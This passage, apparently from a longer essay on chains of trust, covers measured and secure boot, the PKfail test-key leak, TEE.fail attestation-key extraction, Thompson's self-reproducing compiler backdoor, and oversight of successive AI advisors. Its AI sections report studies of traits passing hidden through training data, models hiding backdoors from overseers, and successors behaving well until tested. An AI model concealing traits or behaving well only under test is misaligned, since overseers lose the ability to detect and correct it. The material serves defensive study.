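| Power on | none | nothing | R₀ = 0 |
| 1 | ROM | bootloader | R₁ = H(R₀, B) |
| 2 | bootloader | kernel | R₂ = H(R₁, K) |
| 3 | kernel | application | R₃ = H(R₂, A) |

The final value depends on all three measurements and their order. The computer keeps an ordinary log of the measurements, so anyone can repeat the calculation and check whether it gives R₃. If Mallory edits the log, the result won't match R₃.

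Suppose Mallory has replaced the kernel with his own, whose measurement is M. The bootloader measures it before running it, so the register already contains H(R₁, M) when Mallory's kernel takes control. His kernel can send the chip the genuine measurement, K, but the chip then calculates H(H(R₁, M), K), which is not R₂. To reach R₂, he would need to find a measurement that produces it, which would take about 10⁷⁷ attempts with a 256-bit hash. Restarting the computer resets the register to zero, but then the ROM runs first again. Macaroons rely on the same kind of one-way calculation.

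Mallory could instead replace the bootloader with one that reports K while loading his kernel. That report would be false, but the ROM would already have recorded the substitute bootloader, which is a reason to distrust every later report.

Nothing measures the ROM. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, RFC 9334) notes that a TPM doesn't collect measurements itself and depends on other components to supply them. If Mallory can replace the first program, he can supply whatever measurements he likes. Engineers use the term "root of trust" for a component like this, which others must accept without measuring it.

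The measurements also describe programs only as they were when loaded. If Mallory exploits a bug in the genuine kernel an hour later, the register still contains R₃.

### Secure boot

Secure boot, unlike measured boot, stops Mallory's kernel from running. It checks each program for an acceptable signature and refuses to run any program without one. The computer can do this without outside help, but the check alone gives outsiders no evidence of what the computer is running. Many computers use both methods.

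On PCs, secure boot is part of UEFI, the standard for the firmware that starts the machine. It relies on four sets of keys and signatures:

- The Platform Key controls changes to the Key Exchange Keys.
- The Key Exchange Keys control changes to the two lists below.
- The signature database lists the signers and programs that the computer accepts.
- The forbidden signature database lists those it must reject.

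Secure Boot's signature databases, db and dbx, resemble a browser's root store and its list of revoked certificates. Anyone with the private half of the Platform Key can change both through the Key Exchange Keys.

### Remote attestation

Measured boot becomes useful to other people when the computer can prove its measurements to them. Birkholz and colleagues divide this job into roles. Suppose Alice's clinic wants to send her medical records to a server at Carol's hospital:

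1. A **verifier** sends Carol's server a random number that it has not used before.
2. The server is the **attester**. Its security chip signs the register values together with the random number.
3. The verifier checks the signature. It accepts the signing key because an **endorser**, usually the chip's manufacturer, has certified that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
4. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values, which are the measurements it expects from good software. These come from a **reference value provider**, often the software's maker.
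5. The verifier signs a result. The clinic, as the **relying party**, decides whether to send the records.

The random number stops Carol's server from replaying a report signed before the server was infected, but it shows only that the signature is recent. The measurements may date from the last time the server started, perhaps months ago.

The server can obtain a result from the verifier once and show it to several relying parties, as a traveller shows a passport. Or the clinic can forward the server's evidence to the verifier and ask for the result, as an employer checks a job applicant's references.

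The clinic may still refuse after a good result. For example, a company may allow only the laptops it owns on its network, even if other laptops of the same brand are healthy. Birkholz and colleagues treat trustworthiness as a quality of the other system and trust as a choice the relying party makes for itself.

### The chain behind the report

The clinic needs good reason to believe the verifier, and the verifier needs good reason to believe several others:

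- **The chip maker** must certify only keys that are inside genuine chips.
- **The device key** must stay secret, because anyone who copies it can sign false reports.
- **The firmware** must measure the next program honestly.
- **The reference values** must come from somebody who knows what the good software looks like.

The first two links depend on what happens in the factory. A manufacturer can create a key outside the chip and copy it in, but then it has to protect the key on the way, usually with other keys that also need protection. Birkholz and colleagues call these "recursive problems", and in the end the manufacturer relies on physical security, such as locked doors. A chip can instead generate its own key and never release the private half, but the manufacturer must still make sure that the public key it certifies belongs to the chip.

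The clinic could first ask the verifier to attest its own software. But the clinic would then need a way to judge that report too, so it must eventually rely on a key it already accepts, as Alice's browser does.

### PKfail: test keys in finished products

American Megatrends (AMI) is one of the main suppliers of the development kits that computer makers use to build their firmware. It supplied test Platform Keys and expected manufacturers to replace them with their own. One key's certificate contained the words "DO NOT TRUST - AMI Test PK", according to the firmware security company Binarly (2025).

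Many manufacturers never replaced the keys. In July 2024 Binarly disclosed the problem under the name PKfail. Security Boulevard's *PKfail* (2024) reports 813 affected products. According to Candid.Technology, Binarly found untrusted Platform Keys in more than 10% of the firmware images it examined, with release dates from May 2012 to June 2024.

The private half of one of these keys had also leaked, appearing on GitHub in 2022 according to TechSpot. It was in an encrypted file, but Schneier on Security's *Compromising the Secure Boot Process* (2024) quotes a report that the file's password had only four characters. Anyone who recovered the key and had access to an affected computer could make secure boot accept malicious software. The signatures would be valid, as with eMudhra's weak keys.

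Binarly then set up a free service for checking firmware. Slides by Binarly (2024) report that the leaked key was the most common test key it detected, and that test keys had turned up in cash machines, payment terminals and voting machines. People also submitted 61 firmware images with test keys from Insyde, another supplier, so the mistake wasn't limited to AMI's customers.

Owners have to repair each machine. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, advised them to install their manufacturer's latest firmware and noted that Microsoft and its partners had released a tool for replacing the test keys. Binarly's advisory also recommended treating affected devices as compromised and checking their other secure boot databases. Browser makers could block eMudhra's weak keys remotely, but a payment terminal may go for years without a firmware update.

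Some roots are even harder to replace. Intel's Boot Guard lets a processor check the firmware, starting from a hash of the manufacturer's key that is permanently fused into the hardware. This prevents Mallory from changing the hash, but it also makes it hard for the manufacturer to replace a leaked key, and some Boot Guard keys have leaked.

Measured boot could still have recorded malware that used the leaked Platform Key. But to detect it, someone outside the computer would have had to compare the measurements with good reference values, and home computers rarely have such a verifier.

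### Extracting the keys that sign the reports

Attestation is especially important in confidential computing, which lets customers run programs on other people's machines without showing the operator their data. The processor runs the program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypts the memory it uses. Attestation gives the customer evidence that the program is running there. Intel's versions of this technology are SGX and TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

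In 2025, researchers defeated several of these systems by placing a device between the processor and its memory. Intel's account of the first two attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, acknowledges that both could reach the attestation keys used by SGX. Those attacks worked on machines with an older type of memory. The researchers behind WireTap then extended their work to newer machines. Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, a poster presented in 2026, summarise the results:

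- They built the equipment for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts. Earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000.
- They extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine with the status "UpToDate", the best rating Intel's service gives.
- With that key they could sign reports about programs that had no protection at all.
- They reused an Nvidia attestation from another computer. This let them run work on an unprotected graphics processor while passing Nvidia's check.
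- On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted signing keys from a program inside the protected area.

A verifier had no way to tell the forged reports from real ones. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still received Intel's highest rating. A verifier should also compare the measurements with reference values, but someone with the key could copy the correct values into a forged report.

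An attacker who opens one machine can also forge reports about others. If a verifier accepts any up-to-date Intel processor, Mallory can open his own and use it to sign reports about software running elsewhere. The verifier trusts every such processor, much as a browser trusts every CA in its root store, but Mallory can get a trusted processor by buying one.

### The makers' replies

In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it planned no fix because SEV-SNP wasn't designed to resist physical attacks. Intel (2025) repeated that such attacks were out of scope. Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* reported that Nvidia had acknowledged the problem and was preparing a statement.

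Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) rejects this defence, arguing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against." Chuang and colleagues point out that manufacturers designed server processors for data centres whose operators guard the machines, but many customers adopted these processors to avoid trusting the operator. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with a machine that passes attestation, wherever it is.

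The manufacturers' limit is reasonable for a customer who rents a server from a large cloud company and mainly fears other customers or remote hackers. It leaves the blockchain networks exposed, because their operators are strangers who can physically tamper with the machines and have a financial reason to cheat.

Intel can revoke a stolen key, but only after it learns of the theft. The researchers had set up a bot that produced false reports with a genuine key, and in November 2025 Intel updated its revocation lists so that these reports would fail verification. The new lists help only verifiers that download them. A sample checking tool that came with the bot included an old list and would keep accepting the reports.

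The underlying weakness remained in 2026. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update, and they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. The designers had accepted weaker encryption to protect up to 1 terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

Several services are therefore starting to check that a processor is in a secure data centre, or to accept only specific processors from a list. Birkholz and colleagues had already described the second approach as a way for a verifier to accept only devices in a physically secure place. These checks should keep out the processor in Mallory's garage. But somebody now has to vouch for the building and its staff, so the customer again depends on the operator.

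### The right code can still be bad code

Even if every link in the chain holds, attestation only identifies the code a machine has loaded. A test computer with the malicious version of xz could have measured it correctly, and the measurement would have matched the version its distribution published. Similarly, attestation can identify the weights of an AI model on a server, but it can't show how the model will behave.

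Reading the software's source code before accepting a reference value may not reveal everything the software does, because the computer measures and runs the executable, which a program called a compiler makes from the source code. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson showed how a compiler can add something that isn't in the source.

The compiler he used for the programming language C was itself written in C, so programmers used the existing version to compile the next. Thompson exploited this as follows:

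1. He changed the compiler's source code so that it would recognise Unix's login program and add a secret password to it. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this.
2. He added a second change, which made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes into the result.
3. He compiled this source code and installed the new compiler.
4. He deleted both changes from the source code.

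From then on, anyone who compiled the clean source with the installed compiler got another compiler with both changes. Every new login program accepted the secret password, and nothing in either program's source code showed why. Wheeler's doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), reports that Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it. The dissertation also traces the idea to a 1974 security evaluation by Karger and Schell.

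Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He wrote that he could have attacked another program that handles programs, or even the processor's microcode, and that such changes would be harder to find at lower levels. Measured boot won't detect such a change if the reference value was computed from the same compiler's output, because the altered program will match it.

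### Checking a compiler with an unrelated one

Wheeler developed a test for this attack from a suggestion that Henry Spencer posted online in 1998. Suppose Alice has a compiler, C, and its source code, S, and wants to know whether they match. In the simplest case, C's makers produced it by compiling S with an earlier copy of C. Alice also needs an unrelated compiler, T.

1. Alice compiles S with T. She calls the result X.
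2. She compiles S again, this time with X. She calls this result Y.
3. She compares Y with C, bit by bit.

X and C usually contain different instructions because different compilers produced them. But if C is a faithful build of S, both follow the rules in S, so they should translate any given program in the same way. Compiling S with C produces another copy of C, so Y, the result of compiling S with X, should be identical to C.

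If C contains Thompson's changes, Y won't match C, because T doesn't add the changes to X and X doesn't add them to Y, which leaves Y clean. Recompiling S with C alone wouldn't reveal the changes, because C would reproduce itself with them included.

The test works only if T can compile the language S is written in, the compiler that S describes always produces the same output from the same input, and Alice has a trustworthy way to compare the files. T can be slow and lack features, and it may contain malicious code, as long as that code doesn't affect these two compilations.

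If Alice always used T instead of C, an attacker would only need to corrupt T. If she uses T to check C, the attacker has to corrupt both in compatible ways. She can repeat the test with other compilers and computers, which forces the attacker to corrupt those too.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson asked different programmers to write programs to the same specification. The programs often failed on the same inputs, so their errors weren't independent. Wheeler considered an objection based on this experiment and replied that two compilers might share an ordinary bug, but are extremely unlikely to acquire the same self-copying backdoor by accident. This is a good answer for accidents, but a patient attacker could still corrupt several compilers deliberately, as Wheeler warned. The test is therefore strongest when T comes from different people and has a separate history.

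He formally proved that the test works under its assumptions and tried it on four compilers. These included GCC, which is large and widely used, and a small compiler with a deliberate backdoor, which the test detected.

The test shows that an executable matches its source code, so somebody still has to read the source. It wouldn't have exposed the xz backdoor, which was hidden in files the project released. Thompson suggested in his abstract that trusting the people who wrote a program might matter more than trusting a statement that it is free of Trojan horses, but xz's users had trusted its maintainers.

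## How a chain of AI advisors would work, and what has been tested

Attestation can confirm which AI model a server is running, but someone still has to judge whether the model's advice is good. That becomes hard once the advice goes beyond what the people checking it know. One proposal is to use an AI system that people already trust to evaluate a slightly stronger one, which then evaluates the next. The most developed theory covers a single link in such a chain, in which a cautious agent defers to a mentor when it is unsure.

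### An agent that plans for the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, described an idealised agent that tries to collect rewards. It starts with a large set of world-models, which are hypotheses about how its actions affect what happens, and gives each a probability. It updates the probabilities as evidence comes in. At each step:

1. The agent lists its world-models from most to least probable and stops when they cover a fixed share of the total probability, such as 95%.
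2. It works out how much reward each plan would earn under every model on the list, and scores the plan by the lowest figure.
3. It picks the plan with the highest score.
4. It either follows that plan or asks the mentor, who then chooses the action.

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the agent has two plans:

| World-model | Probability | Reward from familiar plan | Reward from new plan |
|---|---|---|---|
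| A | 60% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 30% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| C | 8% | 0.5 | 0 |
| D | 2% | 0.5 | 0 |

The new plan is better on average, at 0.81 against 0.59. But a 95% pessimistic agent considers models A, B and C, so it scores the new plan 0 and chooses the familiar one, which it scores 0.5. An 85% pessimistic agent considers only A and B and chooses the new plan.

The agent consults the mentor whenever its own best score is 0 or the mentor might do much better. To check the second condition, it randomly draws a world-model and a model of the mentor's behaviour, according to their probabilities, and calculates what the mentor would earn. It consults the mentor if that figure exceeds its own best score by more than a random margin.

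### What the mentor guarantees

Cohen and Hutter proved three main results:

- In the long run, the agent's policy earns at least as much as the mentor's.
- The chance that the agent asks the mentor falls towards zero.
- If an event has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the one to cause it, though the mentor still might.

The third result is useful because the designers don't have to describe the event in advance, as long as a program could detect it within set limits on time and memory.

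The proof uses a world-model that matches the real world until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. As long as the event hasn't happened, this "doom model" fits the evidence as well as the true model, so the agent can't rule it out. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep the doom model among the models it considers, any plan that immediately causes the event scores zero. The agent then picks another plan or asks the mentor.

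The agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. If it initially gives the true model a probability of 10% and the doom model 0.1%, it has to be 99.999% pessimistic to guarantee less than a 1% chance of causing the event. Cohen and Hutter point out that designers could improve the starting point by letting the mentor choose every action for a while.

The results assume that the agent's set of world-models includes the true one. The two long-run results also require the set of mentor-models to include the mentor's actual behaviour, and neither gives a time by which it will hold. Except in very simple cases, nobody has enough computing power to run the agent.

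The theorems do not assume that the mentor is competent or well-meaning. The agent probably won't cause a catastrophe if the mentor never would, but otherwise it may defer to the mentor in a situation where the mentor would cause one.

The agent also does not end up behaving like the mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose heads or tails, and heads earns twice as much. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time. That is an improvement here, but it means the agent can gradually drift from the mentor's habits.

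### An agent that copies its mentor

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an agent that stays closer to the mentor because it only tries to imitate the mentor. It acts to the extent that its plausible models of the mentor agree.

Suppose the agent has two plausible models of how a loan officer decides. One gives a 70% chance of approval and the other gives 50%. The agent uses the lower probability for each decision, so it approves with probability 50%, refuses with probability 30%, and asks the officer in the remaining 20% of cases. As the models converge, it asks less often.

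Cohen and colleagues tried this in a small simulation of a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. Clients quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. The imitator chose among about half a million models of the travel agent. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, no client quit. Clients needed a recommendation at about 12,000 steps per run, and the imitator asked for help with about 487 of these, or roughly 4%.

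The simulation met the theory's main condition, because the true travel agent was one of the half-million models. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is often unrealistic, since no computer model matches a real person exactly.

They also proved that events which are very unlikely under the demonstrator, their name for the mentor, stay unlikely under the imitator. The bound is weak, however, and in practice covers only things the demonstrator would almost never do. With two possible actions, a starting probability of 10% for the true model and a setting that makes the agent consider even models a thousand times less probable than the leading ones, the bound is informative only if the demonstrator's own chance of causing the event is below 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰.

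### How one mentor becomes a chain

Both agents ask fewer questions as they learn, and the remaining ones are about unfamiliar situations. A human mentor may be no better prepared for those situations than the agent is. A chain can then form in three ways.

**An AI advises the human mentor.** The agent still asks a person, but the person asks another AI system what to answer. The agent's guarantee is then only as good as the answers the person and the advisor produce together. If people usually accept the advice, the advisor is effectively acting as the mentor.

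Cohen and Hutter allow an AI to replace the human mentor, since their mentor can be "a known-safe policy we would like to improve." In a chain, Agent 1 learns from a person and later mentors Agent 2, which mentors Agent 3.

They didn't analyse such a chain, but one step of their proof holds no matter who chooses the actions. This suggests that Agent 1's caution would carry over to situations Agent 2 has created, if it sees the same evidence. The risks would then add up, so if the person would never cause a certain catastrophe and each agent has at most a 1% chance of doing so, ten agents in a row would have at most a 10% chance.

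**Each system vets a stronger successor.** Here the mentor must judge another system's actions, whereas in the proofs it only chooses its own. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may fail to recognise a series of actions that leads to disaster, even if it would never take those actions. An advisor that has always acted safely could therefore approve a dangerous successor.

Some chains of AI systems already exist in software development. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Chimalakonda and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow in which one AI tool designs a program, another writes the code, and others review and test it. A developer who approves the design without checking every line depends on the designing tool, even if they read only the finished code. These chains pass work between stages with little checking of its meaning, but they don't yet pass along the authority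 to approve the next system.

### Armstrong's chain

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the company InhibOx, made an early proposal for a chain of vetting systems. He announced a paper about it in *Chaining God* (Armstrong, 2008), a post to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. He assumed that self-improving AI was possible and would far exceed human understanding, and he asked readers to suggest how the paper could be wrong.

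According to AI Alignment Forum's *AGI Chaining*, people would first build an AI they could understand well enough to trust. That AI would verify a more advanced one, which would verify the next. If an AI at any level was called untrustworthy, by itself or by another party, diagnostic information would be collected and the chain would start again from scratch.

The restart rule limits the damage from a fault that somebody reports, but it gives no protection against one that nobody notices. It also wastes work when there is a false alarm. If each of 20 levels has a 2% chance of a false alarm, about a third of attempts will start over for no reason.

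In a talk abstract, Armstrong wrote that his approach "reduces the hard problem of friendliness to the somewhat easier problem of trust." Trust is the easier problem only if people can judge the first system. A commenter on the forum post *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* doubted that they can, and asked how people could train an AI to report good arguments about AI safety honestly if they can't tell good arguments from bad ones. Training that rewards arguments people find convincing may instead produce an AI that is good at persuading them.

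Mathematical proof doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) considers an AI that builds a successor only if it can prove the successor safe. Suppose the successor acts whenever it proves, using the same rules of logic, that an action is safe. The first AI then has to prove that whatever those rules prove safe really is safe. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, implies that a consistent set of rules can't prove this about itself in general. The first AI could approve a successor with weaker rules, but then each system in the chain could prove less than the one before. In practice, developers rely on tests instead of such proofs, which avoids this obstacle but doesn't make them certain that a successor is safe.

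### The arithmetic of handovers

Suppose each handover preserves what matters with probability 0.98. If failures are independent and nobody ever repairs one, the chance that everything survives ten handovers is 0.98¹⁰, or 0.82. For twenty it is 0.67. As in a chain of recommendations, linked failures can make the result better or worse:

| Handovers | Failures always coincide | Failures are independent | Failures never coincide |
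|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 10 | 98% | 82% | 80% |
| 20 | 98% | 67% | 60% |
| 50 | 98% | 36% | 0% |

Repair can make a chain much more reliable. Suppose that, after a failure, each later handover has a 10% chance of correcting it. The chance that a chain of twenty ends without an uncorrected failure rises from 67% to 85%, and in very long chains it levels off at 83% instead of falling towards zero. But repair requires somebody who still knows what the first system was meant to preserve. A flawed advisor may also prefer flawed successors, which would make later failures more likely.

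To have a 95% chance of surviving twenty handovers, a chain needs each one to succeed 99.7% of the time. Reliability that high is hard to verify. Even to be 95% confident that a handover works at least 98% of the time, researchers would need to see about 149 similar handovers in a row without a failure. Each real handover would also involve a new and more capable system, so earlier successes might not be a good guide.

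### Measuring whether a weaker system can oversee a stronger one

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) used experiments to try to estimate how often a handover would succeed. They treated oversight as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, and rated both with Elo scores, as in chess. Under the standard Elo formula, a player 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

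Researchers had language models of different strengths play four games against each other: the party game Mafia, a debate, a war game and a contest in which one model hides a backdoor in a program and the other looks for it. They used the results to estimate how a model's skill in each role grows with its general ability. They then calculated how well nested oversight would work, in which each system oversees a somewhat stronger one that becomes the next overseer.

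With a gap of about 400 points in general ability, the calculated success rates were 52% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10% for the backdoor game and 9% for the war game. The rates were even lower for stronger systems.

Engels and colleagues also looked for the best number of steps. Smaller steps make each contest easier, but the chain has to win more of them. A simplified example with the Elo formula illustrates this. Suppose the total gap is 400 points and the overseer's role is worth an extra 400 points, perhaps because a fault is easier to find than to hide:

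| Steps | Gap per step | Chance of winning each step | Chance of winning all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 100 | 85% | 52% |
| 10 | 40 | 89% | 31% |

Two steps are best here. If the overseer's role gives no advantage, splitting the gap lowers the success rate from 9% with one step to 6% with two.

The published rates come from a model fitted to the games, since no one ran a whole chain of successors. They also depend on the assumption that oversight works like winning a game. A real overseer could run many tests or refuse to approve a successor, and a real successor might behave well until it had passed the tests.

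An earlier experiment at OpenAI ran a short chain, though with a different aim. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained larger models on the imperfect answers of smaller ones. On chess puzzles, passing the answers up through models of intermediate size worked better than going straight from the smallest to the largest. However, the small models' mistakes were unintentional, and none of the models was trying to mislead another.

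### When trust in a system extends to its copies

An overseer could avoid a contest by checking whether the new system gives the same answers as one the overseer already trusts. Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems*, asked when such a comparison justifies trust. They define a copy as a system with the same learning algorithm but different training data, or the same data but a different algorithm.

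They use the example of software that estimates how likely a patient is to have absent, minor, moderate, major or extreme hepatitis. They define four kinds of trustworthy copy:

- **Justifiably trustworthy:** It gives every outcome the same probability as the original does.
- **Equally trustworthy:** It gives the same probabilities for the outcomes that matter, such as moderate, major and extreme.
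- **Weakly trustworthy:** It gives the outcomes that matter at least as high a probability as the original does, and the two systems agree on which outcomes are possible.
- **Almost trustworthy:** It gives the outcomes that matter at least as high a probability, but the two may differ on which outcomes are possible.

Each of these relations is transitive, but only for the outcomes checked at every link. Suppose one copy matches the original on moderate, major and extreme cases, and a second copy matches the first only on major and extreme cases. The second copy is then guaranteed to match the original only on major and extreme cases. Ceragioli and Primiero also found that combining copies never guarantees a higher grade of trust than the links had.

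The two looser grades allow errors to build up. Ceragioli and Primiero proved that two identical systems can each start a chain of almost trustworthy copies, and the two chains never agree again. In a simplified version with two outcomes, both originals give a patient a 10% chance of severe disease and a 90% chance of no severe disease. Each copy in chain A moves half of the remaining "not severe" probability to "severe", while each copy in chain B moves a third.

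| Copy | Chance of severe disease, chain A | Chance of severe disease, chain B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 10% |
| First | 55% | 40% |
| Second | 78% | 60% |
| Third | 89% | 73% |

Every copy passes the test against its predecessor because the probability of severe disease never falls. The third copy also passes against the original, as transitivity requires. But the chains now give the same patient probabilities of 89% and 73%, up from the original 10%. The test protects against missed cases but doesn't limit false alarms, so every approval in a chain can be valid while the system becomes useless.

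Ceragioli and Primiero's paper is a work of logic and reports no experiments. Its definitions also cover only questions that someone has asked both systems.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a model can pick up a trait from another without any visible sign of it in the training data. Their basic experiment worked like this:

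1. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls.
2. The teacher generated sequences of numbers, with no mention of owls.
3. The researchers discarded any output that wasn't a plain list of numbers.
4. They trained a copy of the original model, the student, on those numbers.
5. They asked the student about its favourite animal.

The student named owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. The same thing happened with other animals and trees, and when the teacher produced computer code or written reasoning instead of numbers.

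Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. The researchers used a teacher that had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code, and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its output. The student still gave harmful answers to about 10% of ordinary open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for students trained on numbers from normal teachers.

The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. A proof by Cloud and colleagues helps explain why. If two models start from the same internal settings, one small training step on anything the teacher produces moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it. The trait is apparently hidden in statistical patterns that only a closely related model picks up. Another AI model, asked to look for traces of the trait in the data, couldn't reliably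 find them.

In a chain where each system helps to train the next, a person or an AI advisor could therefore read all the training data, find nothing wrong and approve a successor that had inherited a fault. Direct questions to the student did reveal the trait, but the researchers knew which trait to ask about.

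## Which design rules carry over to chains of AI advisors, and which do not

Experiments on AI overseers have mostly tested one link at a time, so advice on building a whole chain has to come largely from older systems. Suppose Alice manages a hospital pharmacy where an AI system, Advisor 1, checks prescriptions. When a newer model comes out, she asks Advisor 1 whether to switch to it. If she switches, the new model becomes Advisor 2 and will later vet Advisor 3. The rules for certificates and credentials can guide these handovers, but some work much less well for advisors than for keys.

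### Rating answers and successors separately

PGP users judge whether a key is genuine separately from whether its owner is a good introducer. Alice can make the same distinction about Advisor 1. Its two years of catching dosing errors are good evidence that it can check prescriptions, but little evidence that it can judge another AI system.

To find out, she needs cases with known answers. She could give Advisor 1 ten older models whose faults were discovered after release, ten sound ones, and a few in which her engineers have planted faults. If it approves four of the ten faulty older models, she has learned something she couldn't have learned from the prescriptions. The test is limited, because her engineers can plant only the faults they think of. It should also include faults that are hard to find, because an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only easy tasks, as Tomašev and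 colleagues point out.

This rule doesn't depend on cryptography, and it carries over better than any of the others. It may also determine how much people can safely hand over. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a hoped-for "Basin of Good Deference", in which AI systems are aligned and wise enough to make each new generation safer to rely on than the last. If no such basin exists, Redwood expects people could still defer to AI systems on other tasks, but not on making further handovers go well. Alice would then keep Advisor 1 for prescriptions and choose its successor some other way.

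### Limiting scope and the number of links

Scope limits carry over well to an advisor's actions. Software outside the model can let Advisor 1 flag a prescription but not order drugs, and can refuse Advisor 2 any permission that Advisor 1 lacked. The limit has to be in that software. When a Chinese certificate authority put its limit in a contract, browsers couldn't enforce it.

Scope limits restrict advice much less than they restrict delegated credentials. If Alice comes to trust Advisor 1 and asks it about hiring, the advisor needs no permission to answer, and it can then influence anything she can do herself. Only Alice can enforce a limit on the advisor's scope, by not asking or by not acting on the answer.

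Alice can copy the path-length limit by ruling that Advisor 1 may recommend a successor, Advisor 2, but that people must test Advisor 2 afresh before it may recommend another. She must also decide what counts as a link. The certificate standard doesn't count the certificate a CA issues to itself when it replaces its key, and an attacker can exploit that exception. An AI company that updates a model without changing its name creates a similar gap, so Alice should count every new version as a link.

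A short chain has a drawback here that it doesn't have on the web. For a given total rise in capability, fewer links mean a bigger jump at each one, and Engels and colleagues found that several smaller steps work better where overseers have an advantage. Alice can instead make handovers less often. Engels and colleagues give a formula for how long people keep control if every handover carries the same risk of losing it for good. At a 10% risk, the chance of still being in control drops below half at the seventh handover. Handing over half as often doubles the time that takes.

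### Nine judges, about two votes

Alice could ask several AI systems to vet Advisor 2 and switch only if most of them approve. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how useful such a panel is by asking nine models from seven developers to judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, for instance whether one followed from the other. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct.

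The models tended to make the same mistakes. Kohli converted the overlap into a number of independent votes with a standard formula from survey statistics:

independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors, which was 0.391. Nine judges give 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. A hundred judges with the same correlation would give 2.5, and no number of judges would give more than 2.6.

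The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Kohli calculated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if they were independent. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, when independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on less than one. The human annotators were more independent, scoring 5.79 on the same measure.

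The figure of 2.2 may not apply to Alice's panel, because many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous and vetting a successor is a different task. The study also used some models that developers have since replaced. But the result fits what Tomašev and colleagues call cognitive monoculture, in which many agents depend on a few underlying models and fail together.

Copying makes this worse, because setting up a new CA takes money, audits and years of negotiation with browser makers, while anyone can start a thousand copies of an AI model in minutes. Alice should therefore count all the systems built on one base model as a single judge. She can get more independence from other kinds of check, such as running Advisor 2 on last year's prescriptions and asking pharmacists to review the cases where its advice differs from what the patients received.

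### Logs that the right people can read

Certificate logs work because the owner of a website can recognise a certificate that they didn't order. A hospital could keep a similar log of every advisor it has considered, with the version, the tests, the recommendation and the name of whoever approved it. With a Merkle tree, the hospital could prove that nobody had altered the entries.

It is less clear who could recognise a bad entry. A patient may notice that a dose contradicts an allergy on record, but can't tell whether the hospital should have approved Advisor 2. Other hospitals and independent testers might be able to tell if they see the test results and not just the verdict. The hospital would also have to keep patients' records out of a public log.

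Bhatia and Neuman object that audit logs mainly serve investigators who read them months later. A user whose task has just failed needs a short summary of what the agent completed, what it undid, what is still pending and what nobody can undo. The logging rule therefore carries over only if someone affected by the advice gets an understandable record in time to act on it.

### Withdrawing trust from everything that depends on it

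If a browser maker removes a root, every chain that depends only on that root stops working, because the browser checks the whole chain on each connection. AI advisors have no such built-in dependence, so if Alice discovers in the third year that Advisor 2 was faulty, Advisor 3 will keep running, even though she accepted it because of Advisor 2.

Alice therefore has to record which approvals depend on which advisor, and make permissions end when she stops trusting an advisor behind them. For example, Advisor 3's permissions could expire every month unless software confirms that Alice still trusts every advisor behind its approval. Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic "circuit breakers" that cancel active permissions all the way down a chain of agents if an agent's reputation drops suddenly or a monitor flags its behaviour. As with macaroons, cancelling permissions quickly requires a check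 with a central service.

The pharmacy also needs a fallback. Browser users can usually go to another site or wait for a new certificate, but patients need their medicines the same day. If pharmacists have stopped checking prescriptions themselves, Alice may keep using an advisor she doubts because she has no replacement.

### The cost of checking every link

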